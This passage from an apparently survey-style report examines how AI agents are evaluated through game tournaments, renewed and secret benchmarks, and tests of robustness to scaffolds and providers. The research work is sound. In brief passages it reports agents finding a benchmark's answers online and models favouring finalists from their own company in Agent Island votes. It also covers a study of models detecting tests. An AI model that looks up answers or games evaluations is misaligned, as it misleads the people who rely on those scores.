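Gemini 4 Carbon leads the overall ranking by 63 points, though it has not played poker. It ranks first in six games and second in two, but last of 39 in Dots and Boxes, where it also produced more than twice as much text per turn as any other model. Such an isolated failure could be a real weakness or a technical fault, and finding out would require reading the match records.

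Plomecka and colleagues acknowledge that their overall rating assumes each model has a single transitive strength, and that it depends on the models, games and matches included. One of their simulations shows how much the choice of matches matters. They removed each model in turn, let the scheduler add it back, and simulated its results from the fitted ratings for each game. The three leading models ended 61 to 71 points below their real ratings, a drop about as large as Gemini 4 Carbon's lead. The simulated scheduler had given them a larger share of close matches than the real one did, which pulled their ratings towards the middle.

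### Agents that write the players

In Game Arena, a model chooses each move itself. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether models can improve a program that plays for them. Eight models competed in pairs in six programming games, such as poker and Core War, where programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. Each tournament had 15 rounds, and before each one an agent had up to 30 steps to edit its code, using the records of earlier rounds. It could not see its rival's code, and the only memory it kept between rounds was what it had written in its own files.

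Over 1,680 tournaments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall Elo rating at 1389, followed by GPT-5 at 1360 and o3 at 1343. Sonnet 4.5 was first in Core War but only fourth in poker. Based on the published ratings, the Spearman correlation between model rankings is 0.19 for Core War and poker and 0.92 for Halite and RoboCode, with a median of 0.66 over all 15 pairs of games. These figures come from only eight models, but they suggest that success in one programming game predicts success in some games much better than in others.

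Yang and colleagues also conclude that models adapt poorly after setbacks. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. This pattern can arise without a failure to adapt, because losses are more common against stronger opponents, who are also more likely to win the next round. Suppose a model never changes its program, and wins 95% of rounds in 70% of its tournaments and 15% in the rest. It would win 71% of rounds overall, but only about 25% of those after a loss.

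The agents' working records give better evidence of weak adaptation. An AI judge, which the researchers checked against their own annotations, found that in almost 80% of rounds o3 made edits with no basis in its earlier results or tests. Only Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in most rounds.

CodeClash also includes ladders of human-written programs, which give a fixed point of comparison as models improve. No model reached the top of either ladder, and Sonnet 4.5 won no rounds against one expert's program. All eight models date from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of the gap between people and today's models.

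*CATArena* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) focuses more directly on learning. Its agents write programs that play chess, bridge, poker and Gomoku (five in a row). After each of the first three rounds, every agent receives its rivals' code and the match records, then revises its own program. One tournament compared six language models in the same simple scaffold. Another compared the best of those agents with commercial coding agents such as Claude Code. The researchers ran each tournament four times.

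Win rates from one round to the next would not reveal learning, because an agent that improves as fast as its rivals keeps the same win rate. Fu and colleagues therefore keep every version of every program, which makes 24 programs for six agents, and play the versions against one another. One of their measures, counter-adaptation, is the average over rounds of

(new program's score against the rivals' previous programs) − (old program's score against those same programs).

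Suppose an agent scores 0.50 in round one. Its revised program scores 0.65 against the rivals' round-one programs but again 0.50 against their revised ones. Its counter-adaptation is then 0.15, although its place in the competition has not changed.

Giving agents their rivals' code may help less than one would expect. Yang and colleagues tested this with three models in Core War. GPT-5 opened its rival's code in only 13% of rounds, but its share of rounds won rose by 7.8 percentage points. Sonnet 4.5 opened the code in 99% of rounds, and its share fell by 1.8 points.

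### Persuasion and elimination

*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game modelled on the television programme *Survivor*, in which seven models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they talk privately in pairs, make a speech to the group and vote to eliminate one player. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two who remain, so to win, a player has to eliminate rivals without antagonising them.

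Murphy gives each model a skill λ, with

P(model i wins) = λᵢ / (sum of λ over all seven players).

The skill ratings come from an extension of the Bradley-Terry model to groups of more than two players. Over 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 had the highest skill at 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 at 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex at 2.86. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games (45%), compared with the 14% expected by chance.

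The formula assumes that a model's skill does not depend on its opponents, but the final votes contradict this. When the two finalists came from different companies, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company than other jurors were. The difference was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and not statistically clear for Anthropic finalists. With two OpenAI models on the jury, an OpenAI finalist would get about 0.3 extra votes out of five on average. The players' names were hidden, so jurors may find arguments in a familiar style more convincing. Whatever the cause, adding more models from one company to the pool could raise the ratings of that company's other models.

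### Measuring unevenness with generated games

An overall rating is less useful if a model's strength jumps unpredictably from one game to the next. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) measured such jumps using software that generates two-player card betting games. The researchers chose 50 varied games from 2,000 and held a tournament of nine models in April and May 2026. In September they added three newer models, bringing the total to 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal, and the models played each deal again with the seats swapped.

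The researchers estimated each model's strength as its average margin in chips. GPT-5.4 had the highest strength of the original nine models at +0.64, just ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at +0.63, while Llama 3.3 70B was far behind at −2.56. They also described every game by five properties, such as how many situations a player can face and how much the best move depends on what happens later in the deal. For each model, they then predicted its strength in one game from its results in the other 49, assuming that strength varies smoothly with these properties. "Local jaggedness" is the typical size of the prediction errors after removing sampling noise:

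J = √(variance of the prediction errors − variance from sampling noise).

J rises when a model does much worse in one game than in similar games, and it rises equally when the model does much better. Llama had the highest value at 0.35, in units that adjust for each game's stakes, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 0.17. The leading models from the April and May tournament had values between 0.08 and 0.12, so their results in an unfamiliar betting game should be easier to predict. J also depends on the five chosen properties, because a strength that follows some other property would look like a random jump.

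For 27 of the games, Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate perfect play, which gave them a standard that didn't depend on the other entrants. Five leading models broke even against a perfect player, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. A player who breaks even against perfect play can still be exploitable, as in rock-paper-scissors. The strongest models tended to repeat the same choice where perfect play would vary it, but the researchers estimated that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips a deal from this.

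### Does a live competition escape overfitting?

Changing opponents make it harder for agents to rely on memorised answers, because the right move often depends on what the opponent does. Murphy expects little contamination in Agent Island partly for this reason. Changing opponents offer less protection in some of Game Arena's games. Mathematicians showed in 1988 that the first player can always win Four in a Row, so an agent that had memorised the winning strategy would win whenever it moved first, even against a new opponent. Checkers also has a known solution, which guarantees at least a draw.

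Developers can also practise against many of the other entrants before a competition, because these are commercial models that anyone can pay to use. The resulting win rate can be very misleading, since an agent that beats familiar opponents may win far less often against unfamiliar ones, as the capture-the-flag programs did.

The scaffold is harder to judge. Game Arena's upgrade raised the ratings of the eight retested models by an average of 66 points, but the cause isn't clear from the ratings alone. The gain should carry over to other games if the upgrade fixed general problems, such as misread moves, but it would be local overfitting if it came from advice about the ten games in the competition.

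CATArena tests how well agents generalise by using variants of its games, such as chess with a shuffled starting position and poker with some cards removed. Its generalisability score is an agent's first-round score under the changed rules minus its score under the standard ones. In two-player games, one agent's gain is another's loss, so these differences must average zero across the agents. The score therefore measures how well agents cope with the new rules compared with each other, but not how much skill they lose. If the new rules made every agent's play equally worse, all of them would score zero.

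Generated games protect more strongly against memorised solutions. Shadarevian and colleagues' predictions of how models would rank on ten newly generated betting games had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the results. These held-out games were of the same kind as the original ones because they came from the same generator. A developer with access to the generator could still train on thousands of its games and become good at only that family. On ten generated games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83.

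### Does skill in games predict other work?

The best evidence for wider transfer also comes from Shadarevian and colleagues, who built six quite different games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. They compared ten models' rankings on these games with their strength on the original 50. The correlations were 0.66 to 0.88 for individual games and 0.95 for all six combined. The correlation was still 0.90 with Chatbot Arena scores held constant, though its 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 1.00. The tournament's models also vary widely in ability, which makes high correlations easier to obtain, and the top six are hard to separate even on the original games.

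Rankings appear to agree less between competitions with different designs. Twelve models appear under the same or nearly the same name in both Agent Island and Game Arena, and their published rankings have a Spearman correlation of about 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash Preview ranks fourth of the twelve in Game Arena but last in Agent Island, where it played only about 55 games.

All these correlations are between one kind of game and another. The only comparison available with paid work is of which models rank first. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks agents on coding work from more than a million sessions, had Claude Fable 5.2 first on 22 November, 107 points ahead of the next model. Fable 5.2 is third in Game Arena, 68 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. One disagreement over first place is little evidence of how well the two rankings agree overall, but a company choosing a coding agent by its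 Game Arena rating would not have picked the Coding Index's leader.

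## How can tasks be renewed before agents fit them?

Testers can renew a competition by adding new opponents, but fixing a bug or booking a flight involves no opponent, so for these they have to change the tasks themselves. How much the tasks need to change depends on what the testers want to claim. An agent that does well on newer bugs from the same Python projects has probably not just memorised the old ones, but it may still fail on bugs in another language or on tasks other than programming.

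### Matching the test to the claim

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) sorted 33 agent benchmarks into four levels of generality and checked whether each held out the right material for its level. Where a benchmark's designers had not made their aim clear, the researchers guessed it from how the paper presented the benchmark.

| What the benchmark sets out to measure | What it should hold out | Benchmarks that do so |
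|---|---|---|
| One task under unchanging conditions | More examples from the same source | 1 of 2 |
| One task as conditions change | Examples from changed conditions | 4 of 10 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Only eight of the 33 benchmarks passed, including some whose designers had only said they intended to add a suitable held-out set. Another 17 had no held-out set and no announced plan to add one. The survey first appeared in 2024, so newer benchmarks may do better.

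WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on copies of real websites, shows why it matters which level of a benchmark is renewed. An agent called STeP led its leaderboard with a score of 35.8%, more than 10 points ahead of the next agent. Its developers had written procedures for the benchmark's specific tasks. For instance, STeP opened a Reddit user's profile by adding a fixed ending to the site's web address. A redesigned site would expose this shortcut, but more profile tasks on the same copied site would not, because the shortcut would keep working there. Even if each procedure had only a 2% chance of failing after a redesign, an agent that needed 30 of them for each job would finish only about 55% of jobs (0.98³⁰).

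STeP's developers did nothing wrong, since they wanted to combine procedures for tasks they knew in advance. But a company that used the leaderboard to judge web agents in general would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### Generating new worlds and games

Software can create as many tasks as a tester needs. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind built an influential early example, XLand, a simulated 3D playground described in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A task in XLand combines a world (the map and its objects), a game (one goal for each player) and a set of co-players.

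Goals in XLand combine simple conditions such as holding an object, standing on a coloured floor or seeing another player. In hide and seek, one player earns reward whenever it sees the other, and the other earns reward whenever it is out of sight. XLand has 12 kinds of object, such as black cubes and yellow slabs, so the single template "hold one object while near another" gives 12 × 11 = 132 goals. Assigning one of these goals to each of two players gives 132 × 132 = 17,424 games, each playable on any number of maps.

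The trained agents earned some reward on every held-out task that a person could solve. One agent could play a version of capture the flag after training on 700,000 games, none of which were capture the flag. Earning some reward is a weak standard, because an agent only has to meet the goal for a moment, but the agents clearly had not memorised these games.

However, like the generated betting games in the previous section, XLand's games all come from one generator. They share the same controls, physics and building blocks, so held-out XLand games test agents on new tasks within that domain, not in other domains.

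### Tasks that do not exist yet

Testing an agent on tasks written after the developer submits it protects better against memorising. The organisers of the Konwinski Prize, a competition for agents that fix software bugs, froze each entry for three months and then tested it on bugs reported in the meantime. The organisers of CAFA 5, a biology competition, went further and asked 1,625 teams to predict protein functions that no laboratory had yet determined. They scored the predictions months later, as laboratories published their findings.

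Both examples come from Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Kaggle. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, they propose treating a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over a network, so a task can be used for only one round of testing. Competitions suit this rule because thousands of teams can attempt a task at the same time, with none having seen it beforehand, and new competitions steadily supply new tasks.

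The rule is stricter than the approach of benchmarks such as LiveBench, which regularly took questions from recent news and research papers. Those sources are public, so a model may already have been trained on them, and an agent with web access could look them up. Freezing the agent first rules out both problems. However, the result then describes a three-month-old agent, and companies release new models every few weeks. Organisers also can't freeze a commercial model that runs only on its provider's servers.

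New tasks can still contain shortcuts. One Kaggle competition asked teams to find artificial "alien" signals that the organisers had inserted into real telescope recordings. The organisers had processed the files in order of their correct answers, so the timestamps revealed them. The inserted signals also used a different numerical precision from the recordings, which left a tiny but detectable difference.

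Choosing tasks by date also doesn't change what kind of tasks they are. The bugs people report in June are much like those they reported in May, so in Kapoor and colleagues' scheme such a test mostly holds out more examples from the same source.

### Variants of the same question

Testers can also get more use from existing tasks by varying them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark at Google around this idea in *Humanity's First Exam*. It tests models on easy questions, without tools or scaffolds. In one question, models see a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter in each word.

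To qualify for the exam, a question had to be easy for people, and at least one of five models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam has 136 families of four closely related prompts, each family built from one qualifying question, for a total of 544 prompts.

The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and across the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%. The lowest score of any model on this stricter measure was 18.6%, for a model that scored above 98% when one success in several tries was enough.

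Part of this drop would occur even if wording had no effect on the models. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will answer four prompts in a row correctly only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The drop is therefore not a direct measure of sensitivity to wording, but it matters to anyone who needs the same job done correctly every time. The stricter score also separates the leading models better, since the top five were within about 2 points of each other on single tries but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on consistency. With 136 families, the standard error is about 3 points, so the exam can distinguish the best of these five from the worst but not always one from the next.

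These percentages would probably be higher on a random sample of everyday questions, because the exam includes only questions that a model had already answered incorrectly. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text.

Variants alone don't keep a benchmark fresh for long, because a developer who has one prompt can write hundreds like it to train on. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google has published only about a fifth of the exam's prompts and has begun a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for new tasks that leading models still fail.

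### Tasks that evolve with the agents

The search for harder tasks can also be automated. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts with 100 tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld. Its system, CUA-SEE, runs several agents on each task and uses the records to judge whether the task is too easy, is too hard or separates the agents well. It then writes a new version that keeps the task's main requirement but adds another that software can check, such as a more exact value or an extra operation.

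Each new task needs a new checker. One AI agent writes the checker, and another produces a correct solution without seeing the checker. Each agent then looks for faults in the other's work.

Wang and colleagues used three agents' results to shape the new tasks over four rounds. They kept two other agents out of this process to find out whether the tasks had become harder in general or only for those three.

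| Agent | Shaped the tasks? | Score in round 1 | Score in round 4 | Change | Mean steps in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 64.8 | 53.6 | −11.2 | 41.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Yes | 61.2 | 49.3 | −11.9 | 44.6 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | Yes | 61.7 | 44.6 | −17.1 | 30.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | No | 59.5 | 46.1 | −13.4 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 56.0 | 44.0 | −12.0 | 31.9 |

The two outside agents lost 12.7 points on average and the other three lost 13.4, so the tasks became harder in general. (Wang and colleagues report larger drops for the outside agents, of 26.9 and 24.0 points, but they measure from the original OSWorld tasks, which had different checkers and gave no partial credit.) Some of the difficulty may come from the limit of 50 steps per task. Three of the agents averaged more than 40 steps in the last round, so many of their runs probably hit the limit before the agent had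 finished the task.

Harder tasks do not necessarily separate agents better. The gap between the best and worst agents was 8.8 points in round 1 and 9.6 in round 4, so three further rounds hardly improved the benchmark by this measure. Its breadth improved more clearly, from 127 different software operations in the original set to 464 in round 4.

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing the tasks during development stops an agent from fitting them. The agent wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and repeatedly rewrote its own scaffold. In one run, the 76 practice problems stayed the same for 15 generations. In each generation of the other run, the system replaced up to six problems that every current agent could solve. It moved to a harder level once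 the best agent had mastered the current one.

Li and colleagues then tested selected agents on 244 held-out problems. The original agent solved 12.7%, the best agent from the fixed run solved 32.0%, and the best from the changing run solved 45.1%. The researchers suggest that agents in the fixed run kept refining solutions to the same problems and were under little pressure to learn anything broader.

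This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. There was only one run of each kind. The researchers also tested nine agents from the changing run and only two from the fixed one, which gave the changing run more chances of a high score. The nine varied widely, and one solved only 11.9%. An agent from the second generation of the changing run already solved 38.9%, more than either agent from the fixed run, when at most 12 of the 76 practice problems could have changed. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from a lucky early rewrite.

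### Testing for skills the evaluator has missed

Renewing tasks helps less if the new ones all test the same few skills. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang et al., 2026) models this as a game between an evaluator, who knows only some of the skills users need, and a developer, who trains for whatever they expect the test to contain.

Suppose that users need skills A, B and C equally, but the evaluator has tasks only for A and B. The developer's resources are limited, so the model's ability levels must satisfy a² + b² + c² = 1. (The researchers' simulation has a similar limit.) If the evaluator publishes its tasks, the developer gets the highest test score by setting a = b = 0.71 and c = 0. The model then scores 0.71 on the test but averages only 0.47 over the three skills. If the tasks are secret and the developer thinks all three skills are equally likely to appear, it sets each to 0.58.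 This lowers the test score to 0.58 but raises the average for users to 0.58.

Secrecy works in this example because the developer overestimates the chance that C will appear, and repeated testing gradually corrects that mistake. Once the developer believes the chance is only 10%, it lets c fall to 0.16, and the users' average drops to 0.52.

Truong and colleagues prove that, when the evaluator tests one randomly chosen task,

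loss to users ≤ 4B × D.

B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. D measures how far the developer's expectations are from users' needs, as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the example after the leak, D is 0.23. If scores run from 0 to 1, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.93, but the actual loss is only 0.06. The theorem shows that the loss disappears when developers' expectations match users' needs, but it is too loose to predict the size of the loss.

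A single random task also gives a very noisy score. Using k tasks per round divides the standard error by √k, but it shows the developer more tasks. The upper limit on the loss grows with m/(m + N), where m is the number of tasks the developer has seen and N is the number of possible tasks. With 400 possible tasks and 10 per round, this fraction reaches one third after 20 rounds. With 40 per round, the standard error is half as large, but the fraction reaches two thirds after the same 20 rounds.

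For a lasting remedy, the evaluator has to find out what the benchmark is missing and add it, for example by following up users' reports of failures. A benchmark that publishes new questions on topics A and B every month remains vulnerable, because developers learn that topic C never appears. In the simulations, the worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely correcting the gaps, which Truong and colleagues consider normal for many benchmarks.

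Correcting the gaps is slow, though. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM, a well-known collection of tests for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Their argument also depends on what developers believe about a secret test, and an evaluator usually can't observe those beliefs.

### Comparing old scores with new ones

If an agent scored 60% on June's tasks and a newer agent scores 60% on July's, the tester can't tell from these scores whether the newer agent is better. The tester needs an anchor, something that stays the same in both months, such as June's agent. If June's agent scores 50% on July's tasks, the newer agent is 10 points better on the same tasks.

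Li and colleagues used the best agent of each generation as their anchor. They ran it again after each change of problems and updated a difficulty coefficient c, which started at 1:

new c = old c × (its score on the old problems / its score on the new ones).

An agent's adjusted score is its raw score times c. If the best agent's raw score falls from 40% on the old problems to 32% on the new ones, c rises from 1 to 1.25, and another agent that scores 36% on the new problems gets an adjusted score of 45%. By the end of the run, c had risen to 3.17. An agent that solved a third of the problems would then have an adjusted score above 100%, so adjusted scores no longer measure the share of problems an agent solved in any set.

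Relying on one agent also introduces a bias. An agent picked for its high score was probably lucky, so it tends to score a little lower on a second run. If its score falls from 40% to 38% for this reason alone, the coefficient rises by 5%, and 14 such errors in a row would double it. The problems in this study did become harder, but the coefficient can't separate that from the effect of luck.

Using several anchor agents, chosen for reasons other than high scores, reduces both problems. Game Arena similarly held the average rating of 15 unchanged models constant. Wang and colleagues ran the same five agents on every version of their tasks, which took 2,500 runs instead of 500. Commercial models make awkward anchors because their providers may change or withdraw them.

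Anchor tasks take less compute than rerunning old agents. If 20 of 100 tasks stay the same, the change in the average score on those 20 shows how much the agents have improved, and the rest of the change in the overall score comes from the new tasks. But developers have had the most time to fit those 20 tasks. If scores on them rise for that reason, the agents appear to have improved more than they have, and the new tasks look harder than they are.

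An anchor also can't show whether the new tasks are worth testing. CUA-SEE adds requirements to a task because agents can already do it without them, whether or not people need those requirements. Some of its tasks may combine operations that an office worker would rarely want together. Brunswik advised sampling situations from the environment, and a process that selects tasks for difficulty moves steadily away from such a sample.

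In *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026), two reviewers examine 50 items from each generated benchmark and reject any item that someone could reasonably solve without the skill it is supposed to test. An item can still pass this check without resembling anything that people do at work.

Generated checkers need a similar review. In 400 of Kimi's runs, CUA-SEE's checkers agreed with human judges 84% of the time. Agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the rounds, but the error rate is still high compared with the small gaps between agents.

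### The case for keeping tasks fixed

The strongest reason to keep a benchmark unchanged is that other people can repeat the test and find its mistakes. The tasks, rules and records for TAU-bench Airline were all available, so outsiders were able to discover that many failures came from the grading. They can't do this with a secret test, so they have to trust whoever runs it. Sculley and colleagues accept this drawback and argue that protection from leaks matters more than reproducibility when the two conflict. They would have researchers repeat the procedure with new tasks instead of reusing the old ones, much as Recht and colleagues did when they collected new photographs for ImageNet.

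Results can be hard to reproduce even when the tasks are fixed. Kapoor and colleagues found that task order affects scores on WebArena because its copy of Reddit limits how often an agent can post. An agent that attempts the posting tasks one after another is more likely to fail.

Replacing every task is also expensive. The full version of SWE-bench has more than 2,000 tasks, and one early agent had a spending limit of $4 per task, so a complete run could cost more than $8,000. With fixed tasks, each agent only has to be run once. If a leaderboard's tasks were all replaced every month, keeping 20 agents comparable would take 20 new runs a month, which could cost more than $160,000 at that limit.

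Research on renewing tasks also needs fixed tests. Li and colleagues could compare their two runs only because both sets of agents faced the same 244 held-out problems. A fixed benchmark may also remain a good guide to how models rank for years, as ImageNet did. Sculley and colleagues say this result deeply surprised them.

Testers can combine the two approaches by publishing some tasks and keeping the others secret. In FACTS Grounding, a benchmark that Sculley and colleagues describe, half of the questions are public. Outsiders can inspect that half, and the difference between a model's scores on the two halves helps to reveal overfitting. The halves may not be equally hard, so testers should compare each model's difference with those of other models. If most models score 2 points lower on the secret half and one scores 10 points lower, its developers have probably fitted it to the published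 questions.

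## How is robustness to a change of working conditions measured?

Testing an agent on a new task leaves its scaffold, tools and instructions unchanged. In real use these conditions change too, and an agent that depends on one of them staying the same may fail at a task it could otherwise do. The table lists the main conditions that can differ between a test and real use for the same type of task.

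| Condition | Typical test | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | One scaffold of the tester's choice | A commercial product or a company's own software |
| Tools | Tools that work every time | Tools that time out, return errors or change without notice |
| Wording | One carefully written request | Many phrasings of the same request |
| Users | A language model playing a customer | People who may be vague, impatient or mistaken |
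| Data | A fixed copy of a database | Live records whose format changes |
| Model provider | The model's developer | Any company that runs the model, with its own limits and faults |

### Changing one condition or several

The basic experiment changes one condition and holds everything else fixed. Leaving out co-players, the effect on an agent is

drop = V(agent; task, usual context) − V(agent; task, changed context).

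This design identifies the cause of a drop, but it can miss an interaction, where the effect of one condition depends on another. A crossed design can detect interactions because it runs every combination of the conditions. Here are invented success rates for two models in two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 32% |
| Model 2 | 33% | 38% |

When the scaffold changes from X to Y, model 1's score drops 8 points and model 2's rises 5, so the interaction is 8 − (−5) = 13 points. A tester would choose model 1 if they used only scaffold X, but model 2 if they used only Y. If the interaction were zero, the same model would lead by the same margin with both scaffolds.

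Full crossing, which tests every combination of conditions, quickly becomes expensive. With three variants of each of the six conditions in the first table, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, while changing one condition at a time from a baseline takes only 13. Testers can save money by crossing only the conditions they expect to interact, such as model and scaffold.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used a small, fully crossed design in which six models each judged whether real conversations with all six of them looked like tests. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's conversations as least like tests. Which model wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in the judgements. Models gave almost the same average score to conversations from their own family (0.50) as to those from other families (0.52). If each model had judged only its own conversations, the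 study could not have separated the effect of the writer from that of the judge.

### Average drop and worst condition

A tester can summarise scores from several conditions in different ways. In this invented example, the average drop is the mean fall from the usual score across the three changed conditions.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | 90% | 78% |
| Faulty tools | 88% | 77% |
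| Reworded requests | 86% | 76% |
| Different scaffold | 66% | 75% |
| Average drop | 10 points | 2 points |
| Worst condition | 66% | 75% |

Agent B's success rate drops less and is higher in its worst condition, but Agent A still succeeds more often on average under the changed conditions (80% versus 76%). A small drop therefore doesn't show by itself that an agent is good, since an agent that fails every task has no drop at all.

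The score in the worst condition is useful to someone who cannot control which conditions will occur, but chance tends to make the lowest score too low. If an agent's true success rate is 80% in each of ten conditions and the tester runs 100 tasks in each, the standard error of each score is 4 points. The lowest of the ten scores will then average about 74%, which is 1.54 standard errors below the true rate. Publishing the luckiest of several variants causes the opposite error, and the remedy for both is to test the selected condition or variant again.

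### Success on every try

A single success rate also leaves out whether an agent can repeat its success. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(success on all k tries) = pᵏ.

If an agent succeeds on each try with probability p = 0.9, its chance of succeeding on all k = 5 independent tries is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. Researchers write this measure as pass^k. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k tries, which for the same agent is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%. Pass^k suits a customer-service agent that must get every refund right, while pass@k suits a programmer who can generate five solutions and keep one that works.

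Real tries at the same task are not independent in this way, because some tasks are harder than others. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth would average 90%, and would also succeed five times in a row on 90% of tasks. An agent that always solves half the tasks and solves the other half 80% of the time would also average 90%, but would succeed five times in a row on only 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 66% of tasks. If repeated tries at a task differ only by chance, 59% is the lowest possible figure for an agent that averages 90%.

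Runs can also fail for the same reason. An outage at the model's provider may spoil every run in an afternoon, and an agent with memory may repeat an earlier mistake. A tester who does all five runs within a minute may miss both problems.

If the company instead sends the agent five different jobs chosen at random, it should expect all five to succeed only 59% of the time, even if the agent always solves certain kinds of job and never solves others.

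### How much the scaffold matters

Kapoor and colleagues designed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to compare scaffolds as well as models, so they ran some of its benchmarks in two scaffolds. On Online Mind2Web, the web-navigation benchmark, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, a scaffold based on browser-automation software, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Model and scaffold interact here, as in the example above, so a leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would favour one company's models.

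A specialised scaffold usually beat a general-purpose one. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of published research, the scaffold built for the benchmark won 9 of 12 comparisons in which both scaffolds used the same model. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialised scaffold won 11 of 12. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons, so a company with many kinds of work might still choose it.

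HAL's most striking cost comparison is harder to interpret because the two agents differed in both model and scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues present the difference in cost as an effect of the scaffold, but separating the scaffold's effect from the model's would require the costs of GPT-5 in BrowserUse and Claude Sonnet 4 in SeeAct.

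Changing only the scaffold can have a large effect on accuracy. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, it moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI notes that scaffolds matter especially for weaker models. These figures come from an ageing benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels "Flawed", and they may not hold for newer models and scaffolds.

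The right scaffold for a test depends on its purpose. Epoch AI suggests using a simple standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading commercial products to find out how much the best agents can do. Adapting the scaffold to each model may bring out more of the model's ability, but also makes it easier to fit the agent to the benchmark.

Even HAL is not a fully crossed design. Hardy and colleagues point out that it lacks data for many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark because runs are expensive. For example, the organisers left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web after estimating that testing it would cost about $20,000. Such gaps can bias a plain average. If testers tend to run the strongest models in the best scaffolds, part of those models' higher average comes from the scaffolds.

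### The same model from different providers

Epoch AI tested whether the same downloadable model performs equally well when different companies host it. It ran several models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and changed only the provider. Scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers rejected requests when busy, returned empty or unfinished answers, or capped answers at a shorter length than they advertised. One ignored the requested amount of reasoning, so the low, medium and high settings all performed the same.

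Epoch AI counted a question as failed if the provider still returned an error after three retries. It doesn't usually do this for its published scores, but the rule reasonably approximates what a customer would experience.

The programming interface can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between its own interface and the standard one most testers use. Changing the prompt and randomness settings moved the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond only between 74% and 80%, and the benchmark has so few questions that this range could be due to chance.

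Kapoor and colleagues also found that some providers replace a model with another version under the same name without telling anyone. A customer's agent can therefore change even if the customer changes nothing. Rerunning a small fixed set of tasks every week would help detect this.

### What the logs explain

A drop in the score does not show why the agent failed. HAL's organisers used a language model to search 1,634 records of agents' work on three benchmarks, and they checked a sample of its findings by hand. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. These obstacles may not have caused the failures, but they suggest that scores depend partly on the test environment.

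On CORE-Bench and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, agents almost always made at least one failed tool call, even when they solved the task. Agents that corrected a mistake partway through a run were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. This is a correlation, and it may arise because mistakes are easier to correct on easier tasks.

Other failures came from combining a benchmark with a particular scaffold. The instructions in AssistantBench, a benchmark of web research tasks, were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information. The scaffold's instructions for that case were different, so some models explained why they had no answer, which the benchmark graded as wrong.

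The logs also showed that some failures would do more harm than others. Some agents used the wrong credit card to book a flight, which a benchmark scores the same as giving up. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the benchmark's answers online. The official TAU-bench scaffold contained real test tasks among its worked examples, so HAL's organisers discarded the results from that scaffold after paying for the runs.

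### Faults, formats and rewording

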